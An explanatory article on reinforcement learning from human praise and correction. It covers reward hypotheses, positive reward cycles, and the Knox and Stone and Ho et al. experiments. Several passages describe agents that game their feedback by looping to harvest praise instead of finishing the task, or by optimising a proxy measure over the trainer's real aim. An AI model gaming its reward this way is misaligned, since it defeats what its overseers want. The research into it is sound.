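# Learning from praise and correction: rewards as objectives and rewards as hints

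## What is a reward, and when is it only a hint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions, learns by trial and error from numerical scores for what it does. Nobody shows it the correct action, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the right answer. The agent tries something, receives a score, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever has scored highly. The field calls all of these scores "rewards", so a punishment is a negative reward.

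A reward can be part of the objective or only a hint about it. In Pong, the 1972 arcade game in which two players rally a ball between paddles, a player scores a point when the other misses the ball. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning in Unknown Environment* treats a player's accumulated points as that player's reward so far, which is natural because winning points is the objective of the game. When a chess teacher says "nice move" or an owner says "bad dog", the reward is only a hint. The pupil does not win at chess by collecting compliments. The owner wants a clean carpet, but the dog could also keep scoldings to a minimum by hiding.

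Praise and scolding are evaluative feedback, which means they indicate how good or bad a behaviour was but not what to do instead. Ho and colleagues (2015) note that people often teach children and animals this way, as when parents give a child stickers or a man scolds his dog. People now teach machines this way too, with a key press for a robot or a thumbs-down for a chatbot's answer. Software turns the key press into a number, so a compliment and a point in a game can both reach the algorithm as +1, and someone has to decide what the +1 stands for.

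### The basic terms

We can introduce the vocabulary with a scaled-down version of an example from *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014). A robot stands in a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3. Its trainer stands just beyond square 3 and wants the robot to come to her.

The robot's state is the square it occupies. It has two actions, forward and back, and going back from square 1 leaves it where it is. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go forward" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The reward signal is the number the robot receives after each action. For now, this is 10 for the step that reaches the trainer and 0 for every other step. Reaching her ends the attempt, or episode. The robot starts with only a list of possible states and a list of actions, and has to find out by trying what the actions do and where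 the rewards are. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, describes this standard set-up.

One reward is rarely a good guide to action, because a step that earns nothing now may lead to a large reward later. Agents therefore aim at the return, which adds up the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the action after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts against immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from square 1 to the trainer has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Poole and Mackworth say a discount factor of 0.9 can represent either a one-in-ten chance at every step that the agent leaves the game or a preference for getting rewards sooner. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic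 and counts only the reward for its next action, while one with γ = 1 counts a reward in the distant future as much as one now.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For a robot that always goes forward, the values of the three squares are 8.1, 9 and 10. For a robot that tosses a coin at every step, they are lower, about 4.3, 5.2 and 7.4, because it wastes time going back. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and then follows its policy.

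The last term, advantage, is how much better an action is than what the agent's current policy achieves on average from the same state. On square 2, stepping forward has a value of about 6.6 for the coin-tossing robot, whose average there is 5.2, so the step's advantage is about +1.4. For the robot that always goes forward, the same step is no worse, but its advantage is 0 because the robot would have taken it anyway. Advantage depends on the learner's current habits as well as the action, which matters a good deal if people praise improvement.

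### What the trainer wants and what the algorithm increases

The true objective is what the trainer wants achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, she wants the robot beside her. The learning objective is the quantity the algorithm is designed to increase, such as the discounted return with γ = 0.9. In Knox and Stone's account, a designer first defines a learning objective in terms of the human's rewards, and the algorithm then improves on that objective with experience. The agent has no access to the trainer's own objective, which they call the task objective. An agent therefore has two levels of performance, one on its learning objective and one on the task, and a high score on the first does not guarantee a high score on the second. In their experiments, many agents perform well on the learning objective but badly on the task.

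If the designer keeps the corridor's reward at 10 for arrival and 0 otherwise, but sets γ to 0, only the immediate reward counts. On square 1, moving forward and moving back both earn 0. Both moves are equally good by the robot's objective, so it may wander near the start for a long time.

Suppose the trainer now gives +1 for every step towards her and nothing for any other step, as in Knox and Stone's example. The same myopic robot then prefers forward on every square and walks straight to her. A reward signal that fails with one learning objective can succeed with another, so it makes little sense to call a signal good or bad without knowing how the algorithm uses it. Knox and Stone point out that if an agent maximises the plain sum of future reward, the same step-by-step praise will, in certain settings, typically produce poor performance on the task.

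### Why people do not simply write the objective down

For some games, the trainer can avoid these problems by stating her true objective exactly and using the statement as the reward. *The reward problem* (2024), a workshop paper on where rewards come from, mentions the Tromp-Taylor rules of Go, which give a computable score for any game and were used to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and its successors. Even there, somebody had to choose a rule set, because rule sets for Go disagree in a few rare cases.

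Outside games, there is usually no rulebook from which to choose a reward. The designer of a learning system that controls home heating might reward it for keeping the rooms at a set temperature cheaply. AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) describes how the people in the house may change their clothes and habits to suit the temperature at different times of day, which can in turn alter the temperature that the thermostat measures. The reward function doesn't penalize such side effects, so nothing in the learning objective discourages the system from causing them. To include them, the designer would first have to foresee them, which is inherently difficult. The article makes the more modest proposal of keeping a record of how the system and its surroundings change over time.

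A reward can be a stand-in for what the designer wants even when, unlike in the heating case, the designer has forgotten nothing. A school may know that it wants effective teaching, but it cannot observe effectiveness directly and has to infer it from, for instance, students' ratings. *Foundations of computational agents*, the textbook by Poole and Mackworth, warns that an agent which optimises the measurement might not optimise what people want. A teacher could raise the ratings by marking generously, for example.

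Defining success is an old problem in artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) start from the idea that a rational agent does the right thing, which they take to be the action that makes the agent most successful. They must then decide how and when to evaluate success. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that in many real problems a valid reward function is as hard to define as the problem is to solve. In many situations, they add, a true reward function might not exist, especially where the only standard is somebody's subjective and perhaps inconsistent taste. One of their examples is a household robot that has to learn where its new owners like things put away. The owners could probably not write out the full list, but they can object when they see a saucepan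 in the wrong cupboard.

The practical reason for using hints is that people can often judge a result even when they cannot specify what they want. A system can use their judgements to build a reward model, which is an estimate of the reward that nobody managed to write.

### Four ways to take the word "good"

Suppose the robot steps forward from square 1 and the trainer says "good", which the software records as +1. She will say it again for each further step towards her. A side door next to square 1 leads to her in a single step, but she cannot see the door from where she stands, so a robot that uses it earns no praise. Whether the robot should use the door depends on how its designer has built it to interpret "good".

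| Reading of "good" | What the agent does with it | What happens at the side door |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity to collect | Adds 1 to its total and plans for more | It stays in the corridor, where the praise is |
| A judgement of the action | Raises its rating of that step on that square, without planning for later praise | It repeats the step that she approved; she has never rated the door |
| An aid added to a stated objective | Adds a bonus to the 10 points for arrival | It compares points plus bonuses on the two routes |
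| Evidence about an unstated objective | Gives more weight to goals that would explain the praise | It uses the door if it concludes that she wants it near her |

With γ = 0.9, an agent that collects praise gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 in discounted praise for walking straight down the corridor, and none for the door.

Adding the praise to a stated objective can change which route the robot takes. On the 10 points alone, the door is better, with a return of 10 against 8.1 for the corridor. The praise raises the corridor's return to 10.81, so the robot now takes the long way round, even though the designer meant the praise only as help. Designers call such a bonus a shaping reward. They can avoid this problem with a bonus presented in the lecture *Reward Engineering*, which is calculated from how promising the agent's state is before and after a step and leaves the best policy unchanged.

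An agent that treats "good" as a judgement does not have to plan for praise. In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone use, for example, the agent learns to predict the reward that the trainer would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The drawback is that the agent relies on the trainer's foresight instead of its own. If she has not thought of the side door, the robot is unlikely to discover its advantages.

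An agent that treats "good" as evidence can go beyond what the trainer has praised, but it needs some idea of why she praised it. She may want the robot next to her, or she may want to watch it travel the length of the corridor, perhaps to test its wheels. Praise for moving forward fits both explanations, but if the second is right, taking the side door is a mistake. More feedback could show which explanation is right, and so could asking her, if the robot can.

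### Does the reward define the goal?

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, hold that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem. The environment sends the agent one number at each step, and the agent's sole objective is to maximise the total over the long run. This view rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be well thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Taken strictly, the textbook definition leaves no room for a reward that is only a hint.

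The rule comes with advice for designers to reward only the final result. *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the book, gives the example of a chess program that receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise pursue captures even if that meant losing. A teacher who followed this advice would give no feedback until the game ended. Saying "nice move" goes against it by rewarding a step toward winning. In terms of the corridor example, this praise is closer to a report of value or advantage than to a reward.

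The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has objected to the textbook picture, arguing that an agent must interpret its rewards. How strong this objection is depends on what the agent receives. Poole and Mackworth describe a game with monsters, prizes and a repair station, but the learner is told none of this and has only 250 possible states, four actions and a number after each move. It has to discover that visiting the repair station is worth anything. It may have to work hard to predict the number, but it doesn't need to interpret it. A dog, by contrast, hears a voice that it must interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the owner comes home, finds a mess and says "bad dog", and the dog has to work out which of the things it did that day the owner is complaining about.

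The dog can be made to fit the textbook scheme. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh et al., 2010) divides the environment into an external part and an internal part, with all reward coming from the internal part. The scolding then belongs to the external part, and something inside the dog converts it into a reward. The rule survives, because the learning process still receives a number and maximises it. But much of the objection still stands, because the conversion is now a separate step that can go well or badly.

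For artificial agents, the designer usually does that step, often without much thought. If a program records "bad dog" as −1 for the most recent action, its designer has decided which action was at fault, how serious the fault was, and that the agent should count scoldings as losses in themselves. The rules of Pong settle such questions, but answering them was the difficult part for the dog. An algorithm that receives only the −1 cannot reconsider the designer's decisions.

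## What happens when an agent tries to collect as much praise as it can?

The simplest way to use praise is to record it as a number and let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the total, as it would with points in Pong. The designer then needs no theory of what the trainer meant. There is also a general argument for this approach, which starts from the reward hypothesis.

### The case for maximising reward

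Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

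Bowling and colleagues then work out which goals the hypothesis is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce one history or another by chance. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest step can express such preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
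- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in someone's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

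The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that one can give every history a score, its utility. A designer could already turn the scores into rewards by paying the agent, after each step, the amount by which the step changed the score of its history so far. But working out that payment may take a complete memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for it, because the utility u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is then

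u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is a reward for that step alone. If γ is the same for every step, this is the discounted return that the corridor robot maximised.

Some reasonable-looking goals fail the conditions. Suppose a designer wants an airport taxi to be as fast as possible, provided that its average energy use stays below a limit. She prefers a slow plan that stays below the limit to a fast one that exceeds it. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin each day to choose between one of these plans and a third that uses very little energy. Both the slow and the fast plan may stay below the limit when mixed with the third, and she then prefers the mixture containing the fast plan. This reversal violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a more abstract example of the same kind.

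*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards on single steps cannot express some tasks. In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and the only requirement is that it act differently in the two states. Whether an action is acceptable in one state therefore depends on what the agent does in the other. Bowling and colleagues trace this case to a failure of the fifth condition.

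A trainer who wants a robot to reach her quickly can express that goal as a reward, such as a penalty of 1 for every step before it arrives. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that if a designer's preferences about a separate agent's behaviour meet certain conditions, some reward expresses her goal. But their result shows only that such a reward exists. A trainer who presses a key when she is pleased may be sending a different one, and only experiments can show whether the behaviour that earns the most key presses is also the behaviour she wants.

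### Early systems that treated feedback as reward

One of the first agents to learn this way was Cobot, a program that lived in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world with hundreds of regular users. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how the program began by collecting statistics on who interacted with whom and reporting them to anyone who asked. Its designers later added reinforcement learning so that it could start interactions and adjust to the response. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) reports that the program received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months. Nobody could have written a reward function in advance for what each user would enjoy, so using their reactions was an obvious choice.

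Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a virtual robot a cooking task in a simulated kitchen by rewarding and punishing it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, they and Hoffman tested the assumption behind such systems, that a person's rewards are compatible with the kind reinforcement learning normally uses. They found that people's feedback leans towards the positive. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page reports the same bias across all situations in the kitchen.

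The imbalance was large, and it didn't depend on the robot doing well. Knox and Stone cite figures from the kitchen showing that 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when the robot was generally at its worst. They also looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear even ten lines in a game, and they too gave more reward than punishment.

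### A corridor in which turning back pays

If a trainer praises generously, an agent that maximises praise may find a way to keep receiving it. For example, a corridor might have three cells, A, B and C, with a goal just beyond C that ends the episode. The trainer rightly praises each step forward with +1, including the step into the goal, and corrects each step back with −0.5.

An agent on C with a discount factor of 0.9 can enter the goal and collect 1. It can also step back to B, losing 0.5, and return to C, gaining 1, and then do the same again without end. The return from this is

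−0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) + … = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

so the agent does better by never arriving. A loop of actions like this one, which returns to its start with a net gain in reward, is a positive reward cycle. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call it a positive circuit. Researchers who add shaping rewards had run into such loops in the 1990s, but Knox and Stone were, as far as they knew, the first to connect them with human feedback.

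Turning back and looping is worth more than going to the goal when the size of the correction, c, is less than γ + γ² − 1, where γ is the discount factor. With a correction of 0.5, this happens once γ exceeds about 0.82.

| Discount factor | Worth of entering the goal from C | Worth of stepping back and forth for ever | Correction needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | More than 0.19 |
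| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | More than 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | More than 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | At least 1 |

A bigger reward at the goal only partly solves the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trainer would have to give more than 2.1 for arriving, and with 0.99, more than 24.6. With a discount factor of 1, no finite reward is enough, because the agent can always go round the loop again.

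The trainer could remove the problem by making each correction at least as large as the praise it cancels, but she would have to do this for every loop in the task, including ones she has never thought about. Knox and Stone suspect that people would find this severely unnatural.

### Do real trainers create these loops?

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on recorded feedback from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took 19 models of human reward, each learned from one person's training session, and had a reinforcement learning agent maximise each model's output under a range of discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit, the worst possible result. At 0.99, 18 failed. Yet the agents collected more predicted praise at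 a discount factor of 1 than at 0, and the five that Knox and Stone watched all went round in circles.

Because the feedback was fixed, the change in behaviour must have come from the discount factor and the way the agent learned. But the people had trained an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained the planning agents live.

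A simulated robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps. The frog moved about once every 0.8 seconds while online workers watched and pressed one key to reward it or another to punish it. The software recorded these as +1 and −1, although the trainers never saw the numbers. Each trainer got an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and a session ended after the frog had reached the water five times or after 300 steps.

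The agent used an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER. It combines TAMER's predictions of the trainer's reward with a planner that repeatedly recalculates the value of every square, using the rule

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the predicted human reward for taking action a on square s, and s′ is the square where the agent ends up. The planner went through all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, so it could find the best policy for the current reward predictions almost immediately. If the agent failed to find the water, the cause therefore had to be what it was maximising rather than poor planning.

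Performance fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 completed all five trips significantly more often than those with 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been due to chance. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exact success rates.

Knox and Stone also searched each of the 42 learned reward models for positive reward cycles and found at least one in 35 of them (83.3%). An agent maximising any of these 35 models with a discount factor of 1 would never choose to reach the water. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half had created a cycle.

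Agents that received more praise relative to punishment tended to do worse. For every discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had higher ratios of reward to punishment than all the others. Some trainers seem to have noticed this. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most people punished more than they rewarded, and a trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key. People can adapt to an agent that tries to collect as much praise as it can, but many in this experiment did not adapt enough.

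### Why earlier systems had looked only a short way ahead

These results may explain why earlier systems that learned from human reward discounted future rewards steeply, a pattern nobody had remarked on. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone looked up the values in earlier work on human reward, in some cases by writing to the researchers, and found 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for the simulated kitchen and 0 for TAMER. One system for controlling an artificial limb used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

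In the A-B-C corridor, 0.7 and 0.75 are both low enough to make the agent go straight to the goal. Knox and Stone hypothesize that the positive bias of human feedback had led designers to choose such low values. This explanation fits the kitchen well, because reaching the goal there ended the episode, but it fits Cobot less well, because Cobot had no final goal to avoid in LambdaMOO.

An agent that looks only a short way ahead depends on the trainer's foresight, as in the side door example, because it cannot learn the purpose of the task from immediate rewards alone. The trainer has to micromanage, and a new obstacle may leave the agent without useful guidance.

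### Restarting the task without ending the episode

An agent can collect more praise by repeating a positive reward cycle than by reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends all future praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). The frog still returned to the start when it reached the water, but the learning algorithm now treated the return as one more move in an endless task, so all the praise on the next trip counted toward the value of reaching the water.

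In the corridor, this means that a step from C into the goal takes the agent back to A. The trainer's feedback is unchanged, but an agent that always goes forward now earns 1 on every step forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Going back and forth between B and C is still worth only 2.1, so the agent goes through the goal.

The same calculation shows why a generally positive trainer does less damage in an endless task. If she adds 1 to every reward, she adds 10 to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, the same change adds more to policies that take longer to finish. A loop may still be the best policy in an endless task if its steps earn more praise than those on the full trip.

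Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now performed about equally well, and those at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Agents at 1 did worse, which is unsurprising because undiscounted rewards in an endless task can add up without limit, leaving the agent little basis for comparing policies. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first known case of an agent learning successfully from live human reward while giving real weight to the distant future.

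The success rates were about equal, but looking further ahead showed an advantage when Knox and Stone changed the starting position after training. They took agents that had already learned to reach the water reliably and started them from each of ten squares off the usual route. Of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. Some agents may have visited those squares during training, so the test is less conclusive than it looks.

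The researchers then blocked the usual route two squares before the water and gave the agents no new feedback. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and one of 12 at 1. None did at discount factors below 0.9. This is better evidence that the far-sighted agents had learned something about where they were supposed to go, as well as which moves the trainer liked, although more than half of those at 0.99 failed. The feedback need not have conveyed a goal, since some trainers said they simply rewarded moves they agreed with and punished the rest.

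### When the agent updates only nearby values

VI-TAMER can recalculate every value because the maze has only 30 squares. In a task with millions of states, an agent usually has to concentrate on states it can soon reach. Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, which does this by simulating possible 40-step routes from its current square and updating the values along them. They kept the discount factor at 0.99 and the task endless, and used new trainers to compare the two planners.

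The problem returned. The median agent took 70 steps to first reach the water with the original planner and 250 with the local planner. Far fewer agents with the local planner completed ten trips. The local planner also made fewer updates, but Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, since even four times as many would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one step.

They again attribute this to the positivity of human feedback. Every square starts with a value of 0. When the agent updates the squares around it, praise raises their values above 0, while distant squares stay at 0. The familiar area looks better than the unexplored one, so the agent stays there and updates it again. The agent never takes the last few steps to the water, so the trainer can't praise them. In maps of the learned values, many distant squares are still at 0, which supports this account.

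Setting the initial predictions high would encourage the agent to explore, but the agent would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had just punished, and she might reasonably conclude that it was ignoring her. Knox and Stone suggest that a lower starting value, such as an estimate of the average reward, could work better, but they did not test this.

In an episodic task, a trainer can avoid positive reward cycles by giving only punishment, which makes the agent finish as soon as possible. To test a case where this is unsafe, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water. An agent that receives only punishment should jump into the pit, because that ends the punishment soonest. The original planner in the endless version of the task again did best. But in the episodic version, agents with the local planner completed ten trips more often than those with the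 original one. Knox and Stone suspect that the local planner, being weaker, was less likely to find the positive reward cycles that would have kept the agent from the water.

For practical systems, Knox and Stone recommend an agent that considers only immediate reward, because large tasks make local updates hard to avoid. For research, they recommend learning that also considers future reward, preferably with the task presented as endless.

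## What do people mean when they praise or correct a learner?

When Knox and Stone's trainers created positive reward cycles, they may have been trying to give the frog incentives for good behaviour and set them badly. Or they may have meant "good" as information about which moves were right, in which case there were no incentives to set. Better instructions might help people set incentives, but if they are giving information, the learning algorithm has to change.

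### Payment or message

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) sets out two hypotheses about how people use feedback to teach. Parents who give their two-year-old sweets for using the toilet might be using them as reinforcement, expecting him to conclude that the toilet is a good place to earn sweets. Or they might be using them as communication, expecting him to conclude that he did the right thing, because otherwise they would not have given him any.

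When a child has only one action to learn, an observer can't tell whether the parents mean sweets as an incentive or as a message, because they hand them over in both cases. A task with several steps can reveal the difference, because approving each correct step may create a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that the learner can repeat to collect more reward. A teacher who means feedback as an incentive should avoid such a cycle, or at least remove it once the learner starts to exploit it, while one who means it as a message has no reason to worry about it.

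Ho and colleagues also built learners of both kinds. The reward-maximising learners add up feedback over time, as the planning agents in the frog maze did. The action-signalling learners try to work out the teacher's target policy, π*, using Bayes' rule:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here P(π*) is the probability the learner initially gave to π* being the target policy, and each other factor is the probability that the teacher would give feedback f for action a in state s if π* were the target. In Ho and colleagues' version, praise worth 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely after a correct move as after an incorrect one, and a treat worth 1 is about 7.4 times as likely. More praise for the same step makes the learner more certain, but the learner gains nothing by repeating the step to get more praise.

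### Dogs on a garden path

The experiments take place on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path two tiles up and then two tiles right to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog must avoid.

Suppose a teacher praises every correct move with +0.5 and scolds every incorrect one with −0.5. The dog can go up, up and right for three praises, then down through two garden tiles for two scoldings, then left out of the garden for one more praise. This brings it back to where it started with a total reward of +1.

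In experiment 1a, 39 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, each watched 24 dogs make a single move. Together the dogs covered every possible move from every tile. After each move, the worker set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between. The dogs had different colours so that people would not treat one dog's move as a continuation of another's.

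The six-step loop earned +1.20 on average. To check whether people understood what they were offering, Ho and colleagues also asked them whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to nothing. Of the 39 people, 35 said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises. In total, 36 people had either rewarded both directions of a walk back and forth along the path or given a longer loop feedback that they themselves said a dog would like. This was not due to general leniency, since the average response over all moves was −0.03.

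The mixed scale might have confused people, because shocks and biscuits look like punishments and rewards, while "good dog" looks like a message. Experiment 1b therefore gave 40 people a purely physical scale, with shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 a purely verbal one. In the physical group, 36 people knowingly produced a cycle, compared with 35 in the verbal group.

Only some of these people gave the feedback that the communication hypothesis predicts. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in experiment 1a by their patterns of response. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house, and the other eight fell into several small groups. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues found just one person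 whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising dog.

Most of the 16 had understood the task, since 11 mentioned the house when asked to describe it. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or they may have assumed that the dog could tell path from garden and would generalise. In either case, their feedback is even stronger evidence against the payment hypothesis, because a dog could collect rewards by pacing up and down the path. But an algorithm that treats each reward as a sign that the move was correct would also misinterpret their feedback. The instructions may have encouraged this style of feedback, because they told people to keep the dog on the path and to get it into the house.

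### Praise for a dog that already knows the way

A teacher might reward each step at first to get the dog started, then stop once it had learned. In experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, but nobody rated it completely unresponsive. It performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, and on day 8 it walked the six-step loop.

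The loop now earned +0.67 on average, about half as much as in the first experiment. By the earlier report's count, 24 of the 37 people still gave rewards that made it profitable. Experiment 2b gave 41 people a longer run, with seven perfect days before the dog walked the loop on day 12. The average fell to +0.19, which can't be distinguished from zero. Rewards for the correct steps before the last one had also fallen, by about 0.05 a day, but were still around 0.4. At that rate they would have taken more than another week to reach zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would eventually have stopped giving them.

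The gradual drop in rewards is the best evidence in these experiments for the payment hypothesis, because a teacher who wanted to remove the loop would have to cut the rewards on the way to the house. But such a teacher could have cut them much faster and would have kept the reward for entering the house, which the participants also lowered. The participants seem more like people who see less need to comment once the dog stops making mistakes. The simple communication model doesn't predict the drop either, since it assigns a correct move the same feedback however often the dog has made it.

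### Teaching a learner that exploits the praise

In experiment 3, the learners responded to the feedback. The experiment had three versions with 180 participants each. Each participant trained one of six algorithms, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling, for ten game days of up to ten steps each. The first version used dogs that made a random move one time in five, and the second used dogs that never did. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto a white carpet.

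The results were similar in all three. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably learned to finish the task. The others typically walked about collecting praise instead of going in. In the first version, the algorithms that were better at finding rewards were harder to teach, and those that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by habit.

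Reward-maximising learners could learn the task. Ho and colleagues ran simulated teachers that punished the dog for entering the garden or turning back, and gave a large reward only at the house. All six algorithms learned the route within the ten days. People had the same buttons but did not find this strategy. They rewarded reward-maximising learners for intermediate steps at least as much as they rewarded action-signalling learners, and in the first version they gave the planners slightly more.

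People may produce reward cycles without intending to communicate anything. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. A teacher could think of feedback as something the dog tries to accumulate, fail to foresee the loop, and then fail to work out why the dog would not go indoors. The judgements in experiment 1a partly answer this objection, because people who saw a list of treats and scoldings knew that a dog would enjoy the total. However, judging such a list is easier than noticing that one's own feedback has produced one. Ten short days may also be too few to diagnose the problem. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers did adapt to their far-sighted frogs.

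The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence about the patterns in people's feedback than about what people have in mind when they give it. Knowing the patterns may be enough for someone designing a learning algorithm. It is unclear how far the results extend to families and pets. The participants earned a dollar or two for training cartoon dogs and a cartoon boy. The learner's world contained no other rewards, and giving a treat cost nothing. Real children and dogs are good at seeking rewards, yet people manage to teach them. Ho and colleagues take this as a reason to think that children and dogs also interpret feedback as communication, but they did not test any, and they leave open whether parents create cycles that their children exploit. They also did not present any of the learners as a robot or an artificial intelligence.

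### The same step, praised and criticised

In the simple communication model, whether a move deserves praise depends only on the move and the target. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether it also depends on what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green tiles, and told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

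Each dog behaved according to its label for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all the trainers saw the same first step. They rated that step on a slider, and the software recorded each rating as a number from −50 to 50.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

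People tended to praise the step after bad behaviour and criticise it after alright or good behaviour. Individual ratings varied widely, and the bad dogs' average of +9.8 is only modest evidence of praise, but their ratings clearly differed from those of each other group. Since the step began a detour, a trainer who was only marking moves as right or wrong should have criticised it every time.

This also helps explain why praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people respond to the learner's current policy, and that this allows three useful ways of teaching: giving less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it, giving stronger feedback for bigger changes, and praising a mediocre action while it is an improvement but criticising it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) instead attributes the decline in praise to boredom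 or fatigue. Fatigue might lead trainers to give less praise, but it would not explain why they start to criticise an action they used to praise.

An action's advantage over the learner's current policy follows all three patterns. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. If the learner always chooses the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3. Once the learner always chooses the best action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3. The best action's own advantage starts at 8 − 2 = +6 and shrinks to 0 as the learner comes to choose it every time.

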